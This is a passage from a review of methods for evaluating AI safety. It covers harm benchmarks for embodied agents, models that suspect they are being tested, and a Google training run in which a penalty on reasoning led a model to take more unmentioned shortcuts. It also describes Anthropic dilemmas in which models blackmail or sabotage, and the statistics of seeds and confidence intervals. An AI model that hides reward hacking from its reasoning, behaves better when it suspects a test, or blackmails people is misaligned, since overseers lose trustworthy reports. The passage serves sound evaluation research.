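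The safe scenes are a looser control than SEAM's twins because they do not match the hazardous scenes one to one. Grok 4.7 caused harm in 46.9% of hazardous episodes and completed only 44.4% of safe ones, so the hazardous tasks were probably easier for it. Subtracting one rate from the other would be misleading.

The benchmark's system prompt does not mention safety, but its last line states that the home and everything the agents see in it are real. Chang and colleagues also tested a version without this line and one with a longer reminder that the people, babies and animals in the images are living beings, not dolls or toys.

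| Sentence in the prompt | Written reasoning | Refusal | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | not reported | 39.5% |
| None | before acting | not reported | 41.0% |
| The home is real | after acting | 27.3% | 37.4% |
| The home is real and people and animals are alive | after acting | 36.6% | 30.4% |

Telling the agents that the home was real made little difference. Harm was 2.1 points lower than with no sentence and no reasoning, which may be due to chance or to the short explanations the agents also wrote. The longer reminder lowered harm by a further 7.0 points and raised refusal by 9.3 points. However, as Chang and colleagues point out, it names possible victims, so it also tells the agents what to look for. A prompt that asked agents to look for people and animals, without saying whether they were real, would separate the two effects. Testing the same prompts on the safe scenes would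 show whether the extra refusals are selective.

Chang and colleagues also tested models trained to output arm movements directly, with no way to refuse in words. They trained some of these further on demonstrations that contained no hazards. After this training, one of the models, π₀.₅, completed 38.9% of the safe scenes, up from 19.4%. Its harm rate also rose, from 19.0% to 34.6%, so an outcome-only learner can become more harmful just by becoming more competent.

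### Taking the scene for a test

Chang and colleagues included the sentence about a real home because agents that didn't see it often called the baby a doll and carried on. An agent that takes a scene for a simulation may do harm that it would avoid in a real kitchen, so the test would overstate how dangerous it is. The test could also understate the danger if the agent suspects a safety test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

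Suspicion of being tested distorts a comparison when it differs between the two conditions. SEAM's harmful tasks and their twins share the same invented websites and names, so any clues in these should largely cancel out, but clues from the hazard itself do not. For example, when a user explains that a pregnant woman should avoid hot water and then asks for a hot tub, the request looks much like a test question. The stated warning may therefore make an agent both better informed and more suspicious, and either could explain the fall in harm. Insisting that a scene is real can also raise suspicion, since people in real homes rarely need to say so.

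Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a related problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. They test models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the same dilemma had a name other than Claude. They think the model was treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in such stories often do. They experimented on models whose initial training took place before Anthropic published its account of the dilemmas, so that the models would not recognise them.

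### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning may show whether it noticed a hazard or suspected a test, and Chang and colleagues used it to sort the harmful episodes by cause. In 48.7% of them, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard, which the researchers describe as failing to look. But an agent can notice something without writing it down, and training can make such omissions more common.

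Google found an example by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these figures for a small run that was not part of any released model:

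| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions showed more shortcuts than before, although its reasoning suggested that it had become much more honest. If the signs in the solutions give a fair count of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model saying less about each shortcut, since the number it discussed openly changed little.

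Google also did a comparable run in which it calculated the penalty without looking at the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. This does not show that the penalty caused the 26% increase in shortcuts, because ordinary training for a high score can also encourage them. Comparing the number of shortcuts in the two runs would help to separate these causes.

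### Training on cases like the test

The Google run went wrong because it penalised a sign of bad behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour, without such a penalty, and still found that a better test score could mean very little.

Their first dataset had about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the fictional dilemmas, and in each one an AI declined to misbehave. For the second, they told the model to think about its values while writing new answers, then removed those instructions before training. In the third, a user rather than the AI faces the ethical dilemma, and the AI only gives advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved in the original test.

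| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good behaviour | 15% |
| Cases like the test, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations, even though the last two models trained this way appeared to have almost stopped misbehaving on the test itself. The model trained on advice did better on the audits, with about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of test-like cases. As in the offline studies that scored learners with their own training estimates, a good result on the measure used in training was weak evidence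 of safer behaviour.

The same thing happened with released models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after training on cases like the test, so the test hardly distinguishes it from Opus 4.5, which had no such training. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from those cases.

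The advice dataset differs from the test-like ones in the quality of its answers as well as in its subject, so the comparison alone doesn't show that training data should look unlike the test. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice dataset to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the advice data barely improved on no extra training (last row of the table). A cleaner experiment would apply the same rewriting to both advice and test-like cases, include versions of both without it, and score all four models on the audits as well as the original test.

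## Replacing the signal with noise

Researchers usually test a harm signal by removing it, but removing part of a system can affect more than safety. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a method for training robots inside a learned simulation. The full system completes 48% of attempts both successfully and safely, compared with 38% without the part that estimates safety costs. The paper presents this as confirmation that estimating cost is critical. Replacing safety-constrained training with unconstrained training lowered safe success to 34%, but it also lowered overall success from 60% to 40%. Of the unconstrained robot's successes, 85% were safe, compared with 80% for the full system, so it scored worse only because it succeeded less often.

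### What removal changes

Suppose a learner receives a penalty of 5 whenever treatment harms a patient, and treatment harms a quarter of patients. The penalty averages 1.25 per treated patient, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Removing the penalty raises the average score for treatment by 1.25 relative to the reference action, so the learner will treat more people. It also makes the scores less variable, which changes the size of the learner's updates. In a simulation, it changes exploration too, because a learner penalised for early harms may stop trying the actions that led to them.

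A shuffled harm signal keeps the size and frequency of the penalties but breaks their link to which patients are harmed. The researcher collects the penalties for all treated patients, redistributes them at random among the same patients, trains the learner, and scores it on true harm. If this learner does as little harm as one trained on the true signal, the information in that signal was not needed.

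Penalties must be shuffled only among patients who received the same action. The reference action's penalties are all zero, so shuffling across all patients would give it nonzero penalties and remove the pressure towards mild actions that the test is meant to preserve. In robot tasks, where costs occur in clusters, swapping the cost records of whole episodes would preserve the clustering.

In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) penalised a simulated robot according to how likely it was to incur a cost and how soon. They then replaced this prediction with a standard estimate of total future cost, rather than with noise, and adjusted the penalty weight to keep the average penalty the same. For one running robot, they lowered the weight from 1.5 to 0.254. They explain that using the same weight for both signals would have tested the effect of "too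 much penalty" instead of a worse safety signal.

Their method also multiplies the penalty by a number that rises while the robot's actual cost is above the limit. With a noise signal, cost would probably stay high and this multiplier would keep rising, so the penalties would no longer match those from a run with the true signal. A researcher could avoid this by reusing the multiplier's values from that run.

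### Random rewards in mathematics

The main evidence that noise can produce large improvements comes from training language models on mathematics. A model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept this procedure but changed what earned the reward. Its main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

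| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a 50% probability) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Knowing which answers were correct therefore added only 7.7 points, although a reader who saw only the comparison with the untrained model would credit correct rewards with all 29.1.

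Much of the gain seems to come from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it already did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

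The same random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. Even for Qwen, correct rewards clearly worked better on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed accuracy on that set by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced steady improvement, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

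Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random rewards the rest of the update has no consistent direction, so a small but steady push from clipping could still matter over hundreds of updates.

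Another explanation, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen had seen the test problems during its original training, and random rewards helped it recall them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also finds that the usual prompt format lowers the untrained model's score, so some of the apparent gain may come from getting used to the format.

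Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, the strength of the starting model. They found that random rewards improved a strong Llama model but not a smaller Qwen model whose training data may have included the test problems. Such contamination is therefore probably not enough to produce the gains, but it may still be necessary, because the Llama model was derived from models that also showed signs of it.

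Their theory measures how much of the push towards correct answers is lost when random rewards replace correct ones. If n of G answers are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the same formula gives the total push that correct rewards would have supplied, so on average random rewards remove all of it in both strong and weak models. The theory helps explain why training is steadier when accuracy is high, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

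*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that training with random rewards produced gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models cannot have memorised. The study took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The quality of the answers cannot explain this difference, so something about the model itself must matter.

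These gains were uneven across runs. With the first set of answers, the best of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%. That run accounted for nearly all of the average gain, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each. With the second set, the gains were spread more widely.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. They recommend testing more than one model family and including random rewards as a baseline.

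### From accuracy to harm

These experiments measured accuracy, not safety, so the 21.4 points can't be used to estimate how much a random harm signal would reduce harm. They also replaced the only reward the model received, whereas a harm-aware learner with a shuffled penalty would still receive its true outcomes and could learn from them. Most of the explanations also depend on abilities from earlier training, which a small network trained from scratch for one task does not have.

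A comparison of harm-aware learners also needs a control that keeps the training procedure and removes only the information. There is reason to expect noise to reduce harm more reliably than it improves mathematics. A random reward does not favour correct answers, but random penalties on every action except the reference action always favour that action, which by definition does no counterfactual harm.

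As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shuffled, randomised or held constant a safe learner's harm signal. The closest experiment, in Jiminy Cricket, tested a weaker signal by replacing a model that rated morality with one that rated pleasantness. The replacement prevented less harm.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) altered the reward instead. In one task, a policy trained only on recorded data had to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward quickly without falling. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright. They replaced every recorded reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies often kept the robot upright longer than a policy that copied the recordings.

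Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this result to the algorithms avoiding situations missing from the data. The recordings stop when the robot falls, so a policy that keeps to familiar situations also keeps the robot upright. In a running task where all recordings had the same length, training with wrong rewards gave no such advantage and mostly did no better than copying the recordings. A harm-aware learner trained on recorded data could be safe for the same reason, whatever its harm signal contained. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check, and the equivalent check for safety would be training with a shuffled harm signal.

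### Four replacement signals

A researcher could replace the true harm signal in four ways:

- **Shuffled:** the penalties change places among people who received the same action.
- **Constant:** every action except the reference action costs the same, namely the average penalty.
- **Reversed:** the penalty for harm becomes a bonus of the same size.
- **Noisy:** a chosen share of the penalties is shuffled and the rest stay true.

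If the learner is safer because of harm information, shuffled and constant signals should lead to more harm than the true signal, even when the learner takes the reference action equally often. The reversed signal should lead to even more harm, and harm should rise with the share of noise in the signal.

The table gives the harm rates that these signals would produce in the two invented examples from the theory section if the learner had enough data for the noise to average out. In the first example, type G gains more from treatment and is harmed less often than type B. In the second, the patients who gain more are also harmed more often.

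| Harm signal | Types G and B, β = 5 | Greater gain with greater risk, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5% | 5% |
| Removed | 25% | 25% |
| Shuffled | 5% | 20% |
| Constant | 5% | 20% |
| Reversed | 25% | 25% |
| Noisy, 30% shuffled | 5% | 5% |
| Noisy, 60% shuffled | 5% | 20% |

In the first example, the constant penalty of 0.25β = 1.25 stops treatment of type B but not type G, just as the true signal does. Any constant penalty between 0.5 and 2 would do the same. Equal results would therefore mean that the learner did not need harm information in this task, even if it did much worse when the signal was removed. The shuffled and constant signals lead to more harm than the true one only in the second example.

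With less data, shuffled and constant penalties can give different results, because a learner may mistake chance patterns in the shuffled penalties for real risks. A researcher can compare the two to test whether variation in the penalties affects harm. When GRPO is used to train a model on mathematics problems, a constant reward has no effect, because GRPO compares each answer with its group's average and the constant cancels out. A constant harm penalty still affects learning because it does not apply to the reference action.

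A rise in harm after the signal is reversed shows that the learner responds to the signal, but not that it needed the information in it. In the first example, reversal raises harm from 5% to 25%, even though the constant penalty worked as well as the true signal. Reversal also pushes the learner away from the reference action instead of towards it. Mirroring each patient's risk around the 25% average avoids this, so that a risk of 10% becomes 40% and vice versa, while the average stays the same.

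Experiments with noisy signals need to test several levels of noise, because learners can tolerate a lot of it. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. It learned nothing at 50%, and a Llama model collapsed at 30%. In the second invented example, the learner makes the right choice until about 44% of the penalties are shuffled, then switches to treating only the more dangerous type. Testing that learner only up to 30% would wrongly suggest that the information in the penalties made no difference.

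Flipping harm labels, as the mathematics experiments did with rewards, would make the learner more cautious as well as adding noise. If a researcher flips 20% of the labels for treated patients, a true risk of 10% appears as 26% and a true risk of 40% as 44%. The average rises from 25% to 35%, so the learner would treat fewer people even if it learned nothing about who was at risk. Shuffling a share of the penalties leaves the average unchanged.

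## Repeated runs and confidence intervals

One run of each learner cannot show whether a difference in harm is due to chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this concern to Henderson and colleagues, who in 2018 reran leading algorithms with only the seed changed and got learning curves that did not overlap. According to the same survey, Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that comparing averages of five runs per game on a set of Atari games gave false positives more than half the time. When they accounted for uncertainty, several well-known improvements vanished or reversed.

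### Four sources of variation

The result of a comparison can change with the training data, the training seed, the episodes or patients in the test, or the choice of tasks. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured the effects of the first three separately. They retrained an agent that operates websites to correct particular mistakes, using three independently collected training sets and eight seeds with each. The hardest of their three tasks was clicking a filter on a job site. The table divides up the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the success rate on that task, with shares calculated from their standard deviations.

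| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Training data | 48% |
| Unexplained by data or seed | 34% |
| Training seed | 10% |
| Screens in the test | 7% |
| Testing the same policy again | about 0% |

The unexplained part is large because a seed does not control everything. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that exact repeatability is often impractical on graphics processors. When Sahu and Pandey retrained one agent with unchanged settings, its success rate went from 5% to 86%. The shares are rough because they rest on only three sets of data. On the two easier tasks, the data accounted for 16–22%.

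Which source of variation matters most depends on the experiment. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a language model with another seed changed its score about twice as much as drawing a different set of 1,000 test questions would. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) instead reran a trained model three times on the same questions. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points on every task measured, but the paper warns against using it to compare models because it excludes variation from the choice of test questions.

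Extra test episodes cannot make up for too few training runs. If R runs are each tested on M episodes,

variance of the average = (variance between runs)/R + (variance between episodes)/(R × M).

Suppose harm scores have a standard deviation of 10 between runs and 30 between episodes of the same run. The average over 10 runs of 128 episodes each has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 3.3. Doubling the episodes lowers this only to 3.2, while doubling the runs lowers it to 2.3. Neither change tests whether the result would hold on other tasks. In Jiminy Cricket, two of the 25 games accounted for about half of the average reduction in harm, and more runs of the same games would not change that.

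### Standard deviation, standard error and interval

Li and colleagues repeated their simulation 100 times, and they report the same averages in two tables with very different margins. These are the results for the linear task with 1,000 patients:

| | Outcome-only: outcome | Harm-aware: outcome | Outcome-only: harm | Harm-aware: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.304 | 2.264 | 0.126 | 0.070 |
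| Margin in the first table | ±0.025 | ±0.027 | ±0.005 | ±0.004 |
| Margin in the second table | ±0.002 | ±0.003 | ±0.001 | ±0.000 |

The first margins are standard deviations, which describe how far a single repetition typically falls from the average. The second margins are unlabelled but are consistent with standard errors, calculated by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of repetitions. For example, a standard deviation of 0.025 over 100 repetitions gives a standard error of 0.025/√100 = 0.0025.

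*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) points out that the standard deviation and the standard error serve different purposes. A hospital that will use one trained policy needs to know how much policies vary, while a researcher asking whether a harm signal works on average needs to know the uncertainty of that average. In the linear task with β = 0.9, the harm-aware learner's outcome is 0.981 ± 0.031. If that margin is a standard error, the standard deviation is about 0.31, more than ten times as large as at β = 0.1, and single repetitions would commonly fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6 despite the small margin.

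A 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple is about 2 for 100 runs. A few runs give a poor estimate of the spread, so the t interval that Bista describes raises the multiple to 2.8 for five runs, 4.3 for three and 12.7 for two.

The difference in harm is 0.126 − 0.070 = 0.056. If the two learners' results are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(0.0005² + 0.0004²) = 0.0006, which gives a confidence interval of 0.056 ± 0.001. In the nonlinear task, the same calculation gives 0.060 ± 0.005. Both differences are too large for random variation between runs to explain.

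### A spread that does not shrink

In the nonlinear task, the standard deviations behave strangely as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | Behaviour: outcome | Outcome-only: outcome | Outcome-only: harm | Harm-aware: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.119 | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.007 |

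With 20 times as many patients, the spread due to chance differences between patients should be √20 ≈ 4.5 times smaller. The behaviour policy's spread shrinks by almost exactly this factor, but the spread in the learners' harm does not shrink at all. The spread in the outcome-only learner's outcome shrinks, but by less than this factor. A constant standard deviation of about 0.066 between trained policies, plus a part that shrinks with the number of patients, reproduces all four values of that spread to within 0.002.

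One possible cause of the variation between runs is randomness in training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples. Data from more patients would not necessarily remove it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in a language model's loss of 0.0082 when both of these varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source alone produced nearly the whole spread, so holding one constant would barely have reduced it. If two actions are almost equally good in many states, small random differences like these could change the policy's choice in all of those states.

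Average harm is 0.096 for the outcome-only learner and 0.036 for the harm-aware one at every number of patients, although policies trained on 100 patients should differ at least slightly from policies trained on 2,000. Another possible explanation is that the program trained one set of 100 policies and tested them on different numbers of patients. In that case, the steady averages would not show that the learners had enough training data. Training several seeds on one dataset, then one seed on several datasets, with the test patients fixed, would show how much of the spread comes from the seed and how much from the training data. Even when the training data do grow, the spread may not shrink smoothly. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) finds that it can change irregularly while average performance improves steadily.

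### How many runs

Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight CRAX methods 20 times on each of the eight tasks at the easiest level to see how confidence intervals narrow with more runs. Averaged over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost, the half-width fell from about 90% of the mean with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. They describe the narrowing beyond five runs as small and use ten runs in their main comparison. But the half-width of a t interval is about 1.2 standard deviations with five runs and 0.5 with twenty, so the extra runs would normally more than halve it, which can decide a close comparison.

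Three runs can also give false confidence. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty because the first three happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the interval's half-width stayed at about 30%, a figure the main text gives for twenty runs and the appendix for ten. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to a robot occasionally failing to learn anything useful. If one run in five fails, a researcher will see no failures 51% of the time with three runs and 11% of the time with ten.

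Intervals this wide hardly affect the finding that PPO is more dangerous than the harm-aware methods, since its cost is often many times the limit of 25. They matter more for the share of settings in which each method counts as safe. PPOLag passes on the hardest level of Point Push with a cost of 24.9, while P3O fails in seven settings with costs no higher than 29. An interval with a half-width of 20% around any of these costs would include 25, so part of the difference between PPOLag's 96% and P3O's 71% may be luck.

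*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs of each learner give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

### Results in two groups

An average can describe a result that almost no run produces. On the job-site task, Sahu and Pandey found that about 40% of runs had success rates near 9% and the rest had rates near 80%. The ten runs suggest two separate groups but do not establish them (p = 0.07). An earlier draft reported no successes in 14 attempts and concluded that retraining could not fix this mistake. Five new runs had success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%, so they withdrew the claim. They calculate that with this much variation, a real improvement of 7.7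 points would look like a decline in 33–44% of single-run comparisons.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons of performance steadier but can hide harm. If eight of ten runs have a harm rate of 5% and two have 60%, the ordinary average is 16%, while the interquartile mean is 5%. A safety comparison should therefore show the individual runs, or at least the worst ones.

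### Pairing and overlapping intervals

Some luck affects both learners alike. If the starting positions in one run are unusually dangerous, both will probably do more harm than usual. A researcher can cancel this shared luck by giving both learners the same seed and analysing the difference within each pair. For n pairs,

variance of the average difference = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2cσ₁σ₀)/n,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the two learners' standard deviations and c is the correlation between their results on the same seed. With equal standard deviations and c = 0.8, the variance is a fifth of what it would be without pairing, so about 20 pairs would do the work of 99 runs per learner.

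Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government with and without the option of paying everyone a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The option lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired runs by seed, but −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated them as independent. An unpaired experiment would have needed about 21 times as many runs for equal precision.

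Pairing runs by seed makes the estimate more precise only if the shared seed gives both learners similar luck, and a negative correlation between their results makes it less precise. A harm-aware robot soon takes a different route from an outcome-only one, and the two may then use the same random numbers for different events. Using a separate sequence of random numbers for each source of chance, such as hazard positions and network starting values, preserves more of the similarity. With recorded patient data, the natural way to pair the learners is to train both on the same patients.

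*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) pairs 50 seeds and computes confidence intervals with the bootstrap. A program draws 50 values at random from the 50 paired differences, allowing repeats, and averages them. It repeats this 50,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This method avoids assuming a bell-shaped distribution, but it can draw only results that have already occurred, so if none of the runs failed, the intervals don't account for the possibility of failure.

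A comparison of two learners should report a confidence interval for the difference in their harm rates. Readers often compare the two separate intervals by eye, which can mislead even when the runs are not paired. Suppose harm rates are 25% ± 3 for one learner and 20% ± 3 for the other. The intervals, 22–28% and 17–23%, overlap, but the difference is 5 points with a margin of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2, so its interval runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points and excludes zero. If the runs are paired and their results are positively correlated, the separate intervals can overlap even more while the interval for the difference still excludes zero.

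### Results that are not independent

All these formulas depend on the number of independent results, which is easy to overcount. Sahu and Pandey tested each of their five new runs on the same 21 screens, pooled the 105 results and reported an interval of 44–63% around an average success rate of 53%. But success rates ranged from 0% to 86% across the runs, and one policy's results on 21 screens are weak evidence of how another training run would perform. A t interval based on the five runs extends from about 5% to 100%. Sahu and Pandey's later analysis of ten runs, which resamples whole runs, gives a more realistic interval of 19–81%, though this is for the interquartile mean.

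Cross-validation creates a similar problem. The researcher divides the patients into, say, five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. Any two of the five training sets have three quarters of their patients in common, so the five results are not independent. In the stroke study, Rhee used five groups and three seeds and treated the 15 results as independent when calculating p-values.

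The Nadeau–Bengio correction allows for the overlap by replacing 1/k in the variance of an average of k results with

1/k + (size of test set)/(size of training set).

With 15 results and a test set a quarter the size of the training set, the correction multiplies the sample variance by 1/15 + 1/4 instead of 1/15, which makes the interval about 2.2 times as wide. Applied to Rhee's figures, it would raise the p-value for the gain of 0.0069 from 0.048 to about 0.34. The p-value for the gain of 0.0101 would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.04, so a result that seemed very strong would become borderline even if the reward is accepted as valid. Rhee discusses the correction only when estimating the smallest gain the study could reliably detect, which the correction raises to 6.6% of one point on the disability scale.

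### Rare harms

Counting independent results correctly matters most when harm is rare. A harm rate of 0.0%, such as Claude Opus 5.5's in the SEAM tests, does not show that harm never happens. The bootstrap is no help, because resampling zeros gives an interval from zero to zero. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the Wilson interval for such cases. After n tests with no cases, its upper limit is

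1.96²/(n + 1.96²).

The upper limit on the harm rate is 7.1% after 50 harmless tests and 1.2% after 320. If the true rate were 1.2%, 320 tests would all be harmless about 2% of the time. A policy with that rate would still harm 1,200 people in every 100,000. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes more than 3,800 harmless tests.

Those tests also describe only the policy that was tested. If the 320 episodes came from ten training runs with 32 episodes each, none of the ten runs produced any harm. The upper limit for the share of training runs that would produce harm in such a test is then 28%.

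Comparing two learners on a rare harm is even harder. Suppose each faces 320 tests, and the harm-aware learner harms nobody while the outcome-only learner harms two people. If the learners were equally dangerous, the same learner would cause both harms half the time. If the harm-aware learner still harmed nobody, the outcome-only learner would have to harm at least six people for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%.

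### Choosing β after seeing the results

A researcher who tries several penalty weights and reports the safest one is selecting partly for luck. Suppose the harm signal has no effect, and the researcher measures the harm rate at five values of the penalty weight β, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. On average, the lowest measured rate will be 2.3 points below the true rate. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. With 14 tests, one for each reward version in the stroke study, the chance is 51%.

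Bista recommends correcting intervals for the number of comparisons, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% error rate by that number. Another remedy is to choose β from one set of runs, then retrain both learners with new seeds and report only the new results, so that any luck that favoured the chosen value in the first runs doesn't inflate the reported results.

In the linear simulation, luck is negligible because the differences in harm between β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are much larger than the standard errors, which are all below 0.001. The HIV results have no confidence intervals, so the differences between β = 3, 5 and 7 could be partly luck.

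### Errors that every run shares

If Li and colleagues repeated the linear simulation 10,000 times instead of 100, the margin of error on the difference in harm would shrink from 0.001 to 0.0001. Every repetition would still use the same equations, the same assumed relation between a patient's two outcomes, and the same harm score, which may count patients who received the reference action. If the score is wrong, more repetitions would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

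A narrow confidence interval shows that a difference would probably recur if someone repeated the same experiment. It does not reflect mistakes in the design. For example, more runs of the stroke study with the original reward would not have shown how much the apparent gain depended on the way the reward accounted for severity.
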